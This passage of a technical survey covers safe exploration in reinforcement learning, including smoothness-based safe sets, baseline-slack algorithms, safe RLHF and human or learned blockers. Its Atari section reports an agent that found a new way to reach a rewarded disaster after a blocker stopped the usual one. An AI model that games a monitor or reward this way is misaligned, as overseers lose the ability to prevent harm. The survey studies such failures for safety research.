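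The method assumes that the designer knows the probability of each movement, the smoothness constant and a safe starting region, but the agent has to learn where the dangers are. Shinde and colleagues tested it on a simulated ground robot that moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise went off diagonally. The robot reached its goal in all 80 runs without breaking the safety limit. With a version of GoOSE that they adapted to check the robot's next intended position, it succeeded in 35% of runs and broke the limit in the other 65%.

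Shinde and colleagues got worse results in a continuous space, where they dropped the return condition to make the calculation manageable. Over 425 runs, the robot reached its goal in 70%, broke the limit in 7%, and did neither in 23%. When the algorithm lowered $\beta$ each time the robot ran out of places to explore, successes rose to 88% and violations to 10%. They attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

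They also applied the method to objects whose weight and balance the robot did not know. A simulated arm had to push past identical-looking containers without tipping any of them by more than about 18 degrees. The algorithm treated the containers' unknown reactions as random movement and recorded positions relative to each container, so that measurements remained useful after a container had moved. In 55 runs, the arm reached the other side 82% of the time and tipped a container too far in 4%. When the researchers assumed more randomness, violations fell to zero and successes to 76%. The version that did not account for randomness succeeded in 36% of runs and had violations in 51%. A real arm then got past crisp cans weighted with rocks and foam in two arrangements. This result is encouraging, but there were too few trials to estimate a failure rate. The method also does not account for containers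 knocking into each other.

### Learning what actions do

Sometimes the designer knows where the dangers are but not how the agent will respond to commands. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) starts from a model that lists the possible results of each action, including the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs whose possible results are all allowed states, each with at least one action in the zone. An agent that stays in the zone can therefore remain safe forever.

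The agent explores the whole zone and replaces each set of possible results there with the one it observed. It then uses smoothness to rule out some of the possible results outside the zone. If pushing a cart with a force of 2 moves it 1 metre, a force of 2.1 can't move it 5 metres when $L$ is small. With fewer possible results to guard against, the agent can enlarge the zone and collect more data. It repeats this until the zone stops growing and the model stops improving.

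Yang, Zheng and Li use this to derive a condition that earlier researchers had mostly assumed, that the environment must be continuous in some way. The zone can grow only if the agent rules out some bad result outside it, but all of the agent's data comes from inside, so something must connect the two. Connections other than continuity would also work. If the designer knows the laws of motion and lacks only a friction coefficient, measurements on one stretch of floor can show what will happen on another.

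The researchers tested the method on three simulated machines without any violations. For a point that the agent steers by changing its speed, the agent found the entire safe zone in eight rounds. It found 96% of the safe zone for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle and 52% for a pendulum. These machines respond exactly the same way every time, and the researchers assume that the agent can start a trial from any state, which is not possible with many real machines.

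The result also depended heavily on how much the agent's initial model covered. In the first task, the agent began with a correct model of a small area around the resting point. It found the whole safe zone when that area had a radius of 2 grid squares, but less than half a percent of it when the radius was 1. An agent whose starting region is slightly too small may therefore make no useful progress.

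### Reducing the computation

The time an exact Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance $\lambda$ of each place. The agent stores running totals for each square of a grid, so a new measurement changes only the totals nearby, and the time per update stays constant.

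The error in this average is at most

$$L\lambda+\text{a noise term that shrinks with more data}$$

with high probability. The first part never disappears, because neighbouring places may really differ from the one the agent is assessing. With a large $\lambda$, the agent needs fewer measurements per place but has to keep further from the limit.

Besides a known $L$ and a safe starting region, the method assumes a bound on the measurement noise and complete knowledge of where each action leads. In a test on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe, its exploration phase took 0.8 seconds, compared with 10.7 for a Gaussian-process method, and it had no violations while the other had one. The paper also reports that it approved 1,979 safe squares, nearly three times as many as the Gaussian-process method, but this figure can't be right because the grid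 has only 1,600 squares.

The new method takes less computing time than its rival but needs more steps to expand the safe region. That suits a planetary rover with a weak processor. For a machine whose trips are expensive, the rival may cost less overall despite its slower calculation.

### When the smoothness constant is wrong

Suppose the tilt in the corridor can change by up to 3 degrees per metre, but the designer has told the robot that the limit is 2. At 1 metre, the robot still calculates that it can safely go to 3.5 metres. The true tilt there could be as high as $5+3\times2.5=12.5$ degrees, so the robot may topple on its first step outside the known region, even though it followed its rule exactly.

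Setting $L$ high is safer but can stop exploration. With $L$ at 5, the robot could advance only 1 metre instead of 2.5. If it could stop only at points 1.5 metres apart, it would never leave the starting region. Yang, Zheng and Li found a similarly abrupt effect in their first task, where the true constant was 1.73. The agent still found the whole safe zone with an assumed value of 1.90, but found only about 1% of it with 2.00.

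They suggest starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the agent makes reasonable progress, without going below the true value. But the agent gets no signal when the assumed value drops below the true one, so it may find out only by falling.

Gaussian processes have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Their safety guarantees require an upper bound on the RKHS norm, which measures how irregular the unknown function is relative to the model's measure of similarity between inputs. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) identifies this requirement as a central obstacle to using SafeOpt and related algorithms in the real world. Unlike degrees per metre, the norm has no obvious physical meaning that an engineer could check.

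Many implementations avoid the problem by choosing $\beta$ by rule of thumb. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states that this forfeits the theoretical guarantees, and reports that an invalid bound on the norm led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a bound.

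*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes LoSBO, an algorithm that decides what is safe from a Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement error, much as the robot does in the corridor. In the paper's tests, LoSBO was safe and performed better than existing methods on several kinds of function. The Lipschitz constant at least has units a designer can understand. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that this constant is usually unknown too, and about as hard to estimate as the norm.

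It estimates the norm from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) had done, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. The estimate has to be deliberately high because a function fitted to the data tends to be smoother than the real one. Even so, the data comes only from places the agent has visited. Measurements on 5 metres of gently sloping floor can't reveal a kerb at 6 metres, so a designer who relies on an estimated constant should have separate evidence, such as a building plan, that the unexplored part resembles the explored part.

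### Treating unfamiliar states as risky

García and Fernández avoid estimating a danger level altogether. Their algorithm PI-SRL, from *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, begins with demonstrations by a baseline controller that is safe but not very good. The agent stores each demonstrated state with the action taken there. When it meets a new state, it finds the nearest stored one and copies the action. The risk function has only two values:

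$$\varrho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if a stored state lies within distance }\theta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To improve on the baseline, the agent adds a little random noise to its actions. If the noise carries it into an unfamiliar state, where $\varrho$ is 1, the baseline controller takes over and steers it back. Actions that turn out well become part of the agent's stored behaviour.

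Without noise, the agent never crashes but also never improves. Adding more noise helps it discover more but makes damage more likely. Suppose the baseline takes a corner at 0.4 metres per second and the robot skids above 0.6. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 causes a skid on about 3 corners in 100,000, but the robot seldom tries anything faster than 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it skids on 16% of corners.

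A small amount of noise may not stay safe, either. As the robot learns that faster cornering earns more reward, its usual speed moves towards the limit. Once it normally takes the corner at 0.55, the smaller noise also causes a skid 16% of the time. A designer should therefore reduce the noise as the policy improves, or stop the agent from learning actions too close to the limit.

The baseline also takes over after the noisy action, so it helps only if it can recover from the unfamiliar state. That assumption seems reasonable for a helicopter that has drifted slightly off course, but it fails if one action can lead straight to a crash. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) adds that the measure relies on nearby states being similarly safe, which may not be true.

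### Starting from a belief about the risk

Mitta and colleagues use counts of real and imaginary observations instead of distances. Their agent can see which states within two steps are unsafe but has to learn how its actions move it. Its prior belief is a set of imaginary counts of how often each action has led to each result, and it adds its real observations to these counts.

The delivery robot could use this approach on the short route. A prior equivalent to 1 fall in 20 trips puts the risk at 0.05, the same pessimistic guess that kept the robot off the route permanently in the earlier example. If the robot goes by the average alone, a prior equivalent to 1 fall in 200 trips lets it start using the route. If $p$ is really 0.03 and falls come at their average rate, the second fall happens at about trip 67. The estimate is then 3/267, or 0.011, and the robot stops using the route.

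Mitta and colleagues add a margin for uncertainty. The agent compares its limit with

$$\Phi=\bar\rho+\sqrt{\frac{C}{1-C}\,V}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average risk under its current belief, $V$ is the variance of that belief and $C$ is the confidence it requires. With $C$ at 0.9, the margin is three standard deviations. The prior of 1 fall in 200 trips then gives a $\Phi$ of about 0.02, so the robot would stay off the short route at first.

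$C$ falls each time the agent returns to the same state, so the agent will eventually try an action that it rejected only because of uncertainty. This prevents some deadlocks, but the robot would become less cautious about the short route by passing the door often, without learning anything about the route. An action whose average risk $\bar\rho$ exceeds the limit stays forbidden no matter how low $C$ gets. If the agent always has another permitted action, a good action with a pessimistic prior can stay untried forever.

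The method was tested on a 20 by 20 grid where an agent had to cross a narrow bridge and slipped in a random direction 4% of the time. The table gives averages over ten agents with five actions each.

| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.33 | 500 | 404 | 54 |
| No information | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| Weak information | 0.01 | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
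| Accurate and confident | 0.01 | 500 | 407 | 14 |
| Accurate and confident | 0.0033 | 500 | 421 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | None | 1,500 | 415 | 991 |

Without information, the stricter limit led to more failures per episode. The agent initially assumed that each action was equally likely to lead anywhere, so near a hazard no action met a limit of 0.01. In that case the algorithm picks the action with the lowest average risk, but at first all the estimates were equal, so the agent chose at random. If nothing bad happened, the estimated risk of that action fell slightly below the rest, and the agent chose it on every later visit. One agent kept standing still next to a hazard until it slipped.

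The weakly informed agents also failed less often than the accurately informed ones at the same limit. Their prior put the probability of slipping towards a hazard at about 6% instead of the true 1%, so they stayed one square further from the edge. But when the agents had nine actions instead of five, the same weak prior and limit made them so cautious that they crossed only 18 times in 500 episodes. Raising the limit to 0.33 increased crossings to 445 and failures from 15 to 39. An accurate prior with a strict limit gave a better combination of safety and success in both versions, but it requires the designer to know the slip probabilities beforehand.

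### Safe places the agent never reaches

Even with a correct smoothness constant, the robot in the corridor may stop too soon. Suppose the tilt reaches a maximum of 9.5 degrees at 6 metres and the floor is level after that. The whole corridor is safe, but the robot stops at 5.5 metres because its sensor isn't accurate enough to rule out a tilt of 10 degrees there. A sensor accurate to a tenth of a degree would let it cross.

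If the floor tilted by 12 degrees at 6 metres, no sensor would help. The level stretch beyond would be safe but surrounded by a dangerous strip, which an agent that only moves through approved places can't cross. Yang, Zheng and Li note that exploring such a region requires starting again inside it. In their pendulum task, the agent missed almost half of the safe zone. They suggest that safe exploration may have been unable to reach the rest, or that their approximate calculation kept possible results that an exact one would have ruled out.

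A return condition rules out additional places. The robot won't go down a slope it can't climb back up, even if there is a charging point and a lift at the bottom. The designer can fix this by counting the charging point as a second home. To explore beyond the 12-degree ridge, a technician could carry the robot across and start a second search from a patch of floor that somebody has already checked.

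## Starting from a safe policy and planning with confidence bounds

The methods for exploring outward need either a warning quantity, such as tilt, or a model of what each action can do. A designer who has neither may still have a baseline policy that causes less harm than the limit allows. That margin can allow for experiments whose risk is unknown.

### Spending slack on experiments

Suppose the delivery robot is limited to 0.01 expected falls per trip, calculated before it chooses a route. The long route causes no falls, which leaves a slack of 0.01. The robot knows nothing about $p$, but it can't fall more than once per trip. If it takes the short route on a random 1% of trips, the expected number of falls per trip is $0.01p$, which is at most 0.01 for any $p$.

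More generally, let $b$ be the expected cost of the baseline policy, $d$ the limit and $u$ an upper bound on the expected cost of the policy the agent wants to try. The agent may try that policy on a share of episodes

$$q=\frac{d-b}{u-b}$$

and must use the baseline for the rest. For the robot, $b=0$, $d=0.01$ and $u=1$. If the long route had a risk of 0.008, the share would drop from 1% to about 0.2%.

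The formula requires a known slack and a limit on how bad one episode can be. If a fall could also injure somebody, and the designer counted an injury as 100 falls, $u$ would be 100 and the share 0.01%. With no limit on the harm, the share would be zero. Liaw and Plaut point out that the two assumptions together let an agent explore aggressively with a known probability.

If 1% of its trips are short, the robot needs about 29,900 trips to make 299 short ones. Completing those 299 without a fall would show that $p$ is below 0.01. The robot can make them in fewer total trips by recalculating $u$ as it collects evidence.

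| Short trips so far, all without a fall | 95% upper bound on $p$ | Permitted share of short trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 4% |
| 30 | 0.095 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 34% |
| 299 | 0.010 | 100% |

If the robot updates the share after every short trip, it needs only about 1,560 trips on average to complete the 299 short trips. Checking the bound this often doesn't weaken the 95% confidence, as long as the robot gives up the short route at its first fall. The bound can drop below the true $p$ only after a run of safe trips so long that its probability is under 5%.

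Slack limits the rate of harm but not the total. If $p$ is 0.03 and the robot makes all 299 short trips, it will fall about 9 times, whether it spreads the short trips over 1,560 total trips or 29,900. Stopping at the first fall prevents most of these falls, with or without slack.

The method also depends on how the designer words the limit. The original rule applied to the route the robot actually takes. Limiting short trips to a 1% share doesn't help under that rule, because each short trip is still an exposure if $p$ is 0.03.

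### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

In a longer task the agent has too many policies to test each one separately. It can instead estimate the transition probabilities and costs, and use these estimates to calculate an upper bound on the cost of every policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach for constrained Markov decision processes whose transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all unknown. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is known and below the limit.

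After each episode, the agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step, $N$, and works out a margin of error

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}}$$

where $Z$ grows slowly with the size of the task and the required confidence. It then adjusts its estimates of reward and cost, $\hat r$ and $\hat c$, in the direction that suits each purpose:

$$\text{optimistic reward}=\hat r+\alpha\beta,\qquad \text{pessimistic cost}=\hat c+(1+H|S|)\,\beta$$

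$H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $|S|$ the number of states. The 1 in the second formula covers errors in the cost estimate. The much larger term $H|S|$ covers errors in the transition probabilities, since an unexpected transition can lead to costs at every later step.

The agent then runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose total pessimistic cost is within the limit. An unfamiliar action has a large cost margin, so a policy that always takes it will usually exceed the limit, but a policy that takes it rarely may stay within it because only a small part of the margin counts towards the total. The agent now works out a share like the robot's 1% for every action in every state.

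Pessimism alone would keep the agent on familiar actions. The reward bonus offsets this by making unfamiliar actions more attractive. Its weight $\alpha$ includes a term proportional to $1/(d-b)$, so the agent has to be more optimistic when the slack $d-b$ is small.

The margins are so wide at the start that even the baseline policy may fail the test. The agent therefore runs the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. This can take a very long time. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept running the baseline for long stretches.

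In one test, a wireless station sends video to a device and tries to keep the device's buffer from running empty. It may use its fast service in at most 5 of the 10 steps in an episode, on average, and the baseline policy uses it once per episode on average. With $H=10$ steps and $|S|=21$ states, the factor $1+H|S|$ is 211. At 95% confidence, the rule keeps the agent on the baseline for more than 35 million episodes.

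Bura and colleagues' algorithm, also called DOPE, uses narrower margins for transitions that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. It also plans optimistically, using the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. In their simulations, both DOPE and OptPess-LP kept every policy within the limit, but DOPE started to improve much sooner. An algorithm that was optimistic about cost as well as reward learned faster than either but broke the limit many times.

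### What small slack costs

Liu and colleagues proved that OptPess-LP's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best safe policy, grows in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. DOPE's bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, reduced it by a further $\sqrt H$ with a variant called DOPE+. They also noticed that DOPE's cost margin can grow after new data, although its proof needs a margin that never grows, and gave a correction. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with the number of episodes $K$, the DOPE+ bound is

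$$\text{regret}\ \lesssim\ \frac{H^{2.5}\,|S|\sqrt{|A|K}}{d-b}$$

Halving the slack doubles this bound, so the agent needs four times as many episodes to guarantee the same average loss. The number of episodes for which it first runs the baseline also quadruples, because it is proportional to $1/(d-b)^2$.

For the video task, where the slack is 4, the bound is about $2{,}350\sqrt K$. No policy can lose more than 10 per episode, so the bound exceeds the maximum possible loss until about 55,000 episodes. With a slack of 0.5, it would do so until about 3.5 million episodes.

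These are upper bounds, so an agent may do better. Bura and colleagues compared several baselines and found that the less cautious ones, which had less slack, led to somewhat lower regret. A baseline closer to the limit often earns more reward, which matters while the agent is still using it. A designer choosing between baselines should therefore compare their rewards as well as their slack.

A baseline with little slack may also help the agent find a better baseline. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, distinguish the baseline's known slack, written $m$ here, from the largest slack of any policy, $M$. If the robot's only known route had a risk of 0.009, but another route, unknown to the designer, had no risk, then $m$ would be 0.001 and $M$ would be 0.01.

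Their algorithm first looks for a policy with a lot of slack. It calculates the largest slack that is still plausible, along with the policy that would have it, and runs this policy on as many episodes as the formula for $q$ permits. It stops searching when a policy's slack, judged pessimistically, is at least half the largest plausible value. That policy becomes the new baseline, and the agent starts to pursue reward. The total regret is of order

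$$\frac{\sqrt K}{M}+\frac{1}{mM}$$

where the second term is the price of the search. In the example, the first term is a tenth of what it would be with the original baseline. The search takes on the order of 100,000 episodes, while the $1/m^2$ in the earlier bounds would be a million. The delivery robot itself has nothing to gain from such a search, because its long route already has the largest possible slack.

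Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays within the limit can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Suppose an agent has two unfamiliar actions, one with slack $M$ and one that breaks the limit, and doesn't know which is which. To be safe in both cases, it can try them in only about a fraction $m/M$ of its episodes. Each trial gives information proportional to $M^2$, so the agent gains about $mM$ per episode on average and needs about $1/(mM)$ episodes to tell the actions apart, however it uses the data.

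### What "zero violation" means

Each of these algorithms guarantees zero constraint violation with high probability, meaning that the *expected* cost of each policy the agent runs stays within the limit. A robot with a 1% chance of falling on each trip has zero violation under a limit of 0.01, even after 10,000 trips and about 100 falls. In the video task, a policy that used the fast service at all 10 steps in half of the episodes, and never in the others, would also comply.

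Other papers use similar words for weaker guarantees. Yu and colleagues distinguish soft violation, which lets episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, from hard violation, which sums only the excesses. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds cumulative violation and states that this does not imply safety in every episode. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), "strict feasibility" means the policy returned at the end has zero violation.

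The table shows what the delivery robot could do under each guarantee with a limit of 0.01.

| Guarantee | Behaviour it still permits |
|---|---|
| No soft violation in total | Alternating between policies with risks of 0 and 0.02 |
| Hard violation that grows more slowly than the number of trips | Breaking the limit on many trips, provided the average excess shrinks towards zero |
| Zero violation by the final policy | Breaking the limit throughout training |
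| Zero violation in every episode | Falling on 1% of trips, indefinitely |

The guarantee in the last row is useful when harm can be repaired and the designer cares how often it happens. If even one failure is unacceptable, the designer has to set the limit near zero. For a baseline with no risk, the slack equals the limit, so with a limit of one in a million, the robot could at first take the short route only once in a million trips.

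The guarantee also holds only with high probability. With 95% confidence, there is up to a 5% chance that some confidence bound is wrong, and in that case the theorem does not limit the cost, which could reach the maximum possible in an episode.

### When the baseline's cost is unknown

Designers often have a controller that seems safe but have never measured its cost. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) address this problem for agents with several aims, such as speed and battery life.

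With several aims, there is usually no single best policy, so the agent looks for one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on another. The agent has to compare only safe policies, though it doesn't yet know which those are. If it found the Pareto optimal policies first and then removed the unsafe ones, it could be left with none. For example, if one dangerous route were both the fastest and the most economical, it would be the only Pareto optimal route.

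Li and colleagues' algorithm learns one main policy for the designer's chosen balance of aims. It also runs a separate policy for each aim, to learn how well a safe agent could do by pursuing that aim alone. It mixes all of these policies with the baseline using the same kind of rule, so every policy it runs stays within the limit. A second version explores first, then uses the data to calculate a safe policy for any balance the designer later chooses. Either version can limit the expected cost of a whole episode or a single step.

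Small slack worsens the error bound more here. The part of the bound that involves slack grows with $1/(d-b)^2$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. By this bound, an agent with half the slack may need 16 times as many episodes.

To estimate the baseline's cost, the agent simply runs the baseline. Suppose its average cost over $t$ episodes is $\bar b$ and the most an episode can cost is $c_{\max}$. The agent stops when

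$$d-\bar b\ \ge\ 3\,c_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4nT/\delta)}{2t}}$$

where $n$ is the number of constraints, $T$ the total number of episodes planned and $\delta$ the permitted probability of error. It then adds one third of the right-hand side to $\bar b$ and treats the sum as the baseline's true cost. If the baseline really is within the limit, the agent stays within it during this stage as well.

This works well for costs that accumulate steadily but badly for rare events. Suppose the robot plans 10 million trips, with $\delta$ at 0.05, and never falls on the long route. It would need about 920,000 trips before it could stop, and would then assume that the risk of a fall is 0.0033. The exact calculation used earlier gives the same bound with 95% confidence after 898 trips without a fall. Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as it did for the offline shield of Galesloot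 and colleagues. The designer should therefore measure the baseline by the exact method and give the result to the algorithm.

If no safe policy is known, some violation is unavoidable. Li and colleagues' algorithm then starts with a stage in which it may break the limit while it searches for a policy with slack. The total violation is "constant", meaning it doesn't grow with the number of episodes afterwards, but it can still be large. For a task the size of the video example, the first stage could last on the order of 350,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms. Liu and colleagues' algorithm handles the same situation, but its bound covers only soft violation.

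### Switching to the safe policy in mid-episode

All of these algorithms choose a policy before the episode starts. They also store separate counts for every state, which is impossible for a robot with cameras and continuous movement. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* adapts the approach to such robots with an algorithm called SOOPER. Its baseline, the "prior" policy, comes from a simulator or recorded data and can take over at any step.

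The agent learns a model of how the environment responds, including how uncertain each prediction is. Before each step it adds the cost it has incurred so far, $C_t$, to a pessimistic estimate $\bar Q$ of what will follow if it takes the proposed action and then hands over to the prior policy. It goes ahead only if

$$C_t+\gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

Suppose a robot may scrape the wall five times per trip and has already done so twice. If squeezing through a gap and then continuing cautiously would add at most 2.5 scrapes, ignoring the discount, the robot may go ahead. If it knows the gap less well and the upper estimate is 3.5, the prior policy takes over. When the only cost is a crash, $C_t$ stays at zero until the crash happens, so the decision depends entirely on $\bar Q$.

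The agent plans its next policy in the learned model, where it can crash without harm. A simulated run ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can collect more reward itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. The bonus is useful even where the expected reward is low, because learning more about those situations may show that a more rewarding policy is safe.

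*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and that the average loss of reward tends to zero. The proof requires known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the RKHS norm, which engineers can rarely check. It also assumes that the prior policy is at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state, including states that only the new policy would reach. For example, a prior policy that drives a car well at low speed may not meet this condition if it has to take over at high speed.

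The practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. The proof does not cover this estimate, so whether it works must be tested experimentally. In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the prior policy under altered physics and then continued training under the true physics. SOOPER was the only one of four methods that kept the average cost within the limit throughout training in all five tasks. It earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit when the agent balanced a pole using only camera images, and when the prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps of another task.

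The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without touching them. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the researchers repeated the experiment only five times and reported averages, so the result doesn't establish how often such a car would hit something. They list two topics for future work: limits on the probability of entering particular states, and agents that learn without resets.

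### Learning from human judgements without leaving the safe region

Safe RLHF trains a language model on separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. It uses a Lagrangian method, so the model may break its harm limit while the penalty adjusts. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) require every version of the model produced during training to stay within the limit, because people may evaluate or even deploy these versions. The requirement also covers the slightly altered copies that some methods create to test which changes help.

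Their algorithm measures how far the current policy is above each required level of harmlessness, which is its margin $h_i$, and maximises

$$V_r+\eta\sum_i\log h_i$$

where $V_r$ is expected helpfulness and $\eta$ is a small positive weight. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the penalty pushes the policy back before it reaches the boundary. This protects the policy only if each update is small enough not to jump across. The algorithm therefore sets the size of each update from cautious estimates of the margins and of how fast they are changing.

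All of these estimates come from labellers, who judge whether individual responses are harmless enough. These judgements give the margins. Labellers also compare responses from the current policy with responses from an altered copy, which shows the effect of the alteration. Both policies use the same random numbers, so their responses differ only where the alteration changed a choice of words, and the comparison is much less noisy.

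The guarantee has several requirements:

- The designer must start with a policy that is known to meet every harmlessness requirement with some margin, for example a model trained on carefully chosen answers.
- The designer must know the link function, which converts a response's true margin into the probability that a labeller approves of it.
- The policy's behaviour must change smoothly with its parameters, by a known amount.
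- Near the boundary, there must always be some change that improves all the tight constraints at once.

The second requirement is the hardest to check. Under the most common link function, if 60% of labellers approve of a response, its margin is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If labellers are too lenient and only 50% should have approved, the true margin is zero. Collecting more judgements from the same labellers would narrow the algorithm's confidence bounds around the wrong margin.

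The number of judgements is also a serious obstacle. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted policy, a model with $k$ adjustable parameters needs on the order of

$$\varepsilon^{-8}+k^5\,\varepsilon^{-7}$$

human answers, apart from logarithms. With only ten parameters and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the second term is already a trillion. Chen and colleagues describe the leading term as independent of the number of parameters, but the first term is larger only when $\varepsilon$ is below $k^{-5}$, which is 0.00001 for ten parameters. For a language model, the theorem therefore shows that safe learning of this kind is possible in principle, but it can't tell a designer how many labellers to hire.

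Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small artificial task and on a language model. Its margins stayed positive throughout training in both. A Lagrangian-type method repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer to the best achievable reward. As in Safe RLHF, the margin is an average over responses, so it can stay positive in every round of training even if the model occasionally writes something seriously harmful.

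## Asking a supervisor when the risk is unknown

An agent that uses its slack for experiments still has to try each unfamiliar action itself. If somebody already knows that the floor of the short route is slippery, the delivery robot could learn this from them instead of by falling. In one design, a supervisor with such knowledge watches everything the agent does and blocks dangerous actions. In another, the agent decides when it needs help, and the supervisor then acts in its place or shows it what to do.

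To block an action, a supervisor has to recognise the danger before it happens, whereas a supervisor who answers the agent's request only has to act safely. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking where the supervisor can recognise risky actions, because it disturbs the agent least. But they expect that in complex environments, people will avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complicated and unfamiliar. Those people might not notice the danger if an agent began one.

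### Blocking disasters during training

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested blocking on three Atari games. For about the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a disastrous action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed. They set it to block even doubtful actions, because missing a disaster was worse than blocking a safe action.

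Losing a video game does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which events would count as disasters. These were moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The agent could avoid each of these at the last moment, so the person supervising it needed no skill at the games. Blocking is harder when the mistake that makes harm unavoidable comes long before the harm.

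Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier blocker for Road Runner had failed because the agent could score more by dying at the right time and repeating the first level than by playing the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. This position looked different from most others, which is probably why the blocker failed there, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which reduced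 the average death rate by a factor of 20.

An agent that earns reward from a disaster will repeat any blocker mistake that lets the disaster through. A blocker's accuracy on held-out examples may therefore be a poor guide to its failures in use. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human supervisor back for further periods as the agent's behaviour changes.

The blocker also has to stay in place after training. In every game, a comparison agent that was penalized for disasters but not blocked after the human phase kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, even a skilled agent attempted about 1.2 disasters per 100 episodes while its network was still learning. The attempts stopped when the researchers froze the network and had the agent always take its preferred action. They attribute the attempts mainly to the kind of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described.

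### The labour behind a blocker

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

$$C = t\times\rho\times N$$

where $t$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ the number of observations for each dangerous one, and $N$ the number of dangerous examples the blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low because an untrained agent often attempts disastrous actions. After 200,000 frames the Pong agent had mostly learned to avoid them, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had avoided them this well from the start, someone would have had to watch it for 110 days without a break to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimate it would take at least a year. They conclude that their method would not scale to harder environments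 unless it required much less human labour.

A perfect supervisor could collect the 120 examples without any harm, but one who missed 2% of them would let through 2.4 disasters on average. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out danger early. This would reduce the time the supervisor has to watch, but the supervisor would still miss the same share of dangerous actions.

Blocking also hides what would have happened. If a technician stops the delivery robot on 20 of its first 100 short trips, nobody learns how many of those 20 would have ended in a fall, so the designer still can't tell whether $p$ is 0.005 or 0.03. A blocker trained on these decisions learns the technician's opinion of the risk, which may be quite different from the actual risk.

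Human labour still limits recent work on robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that most systems rely on an operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the robot's policy, with human takeover as a backup. This could save a lot of watching, but safety depends on the human backup until the second agent has learned which unfamiliar actions are dangerous.

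### Planning for the worst plausible world

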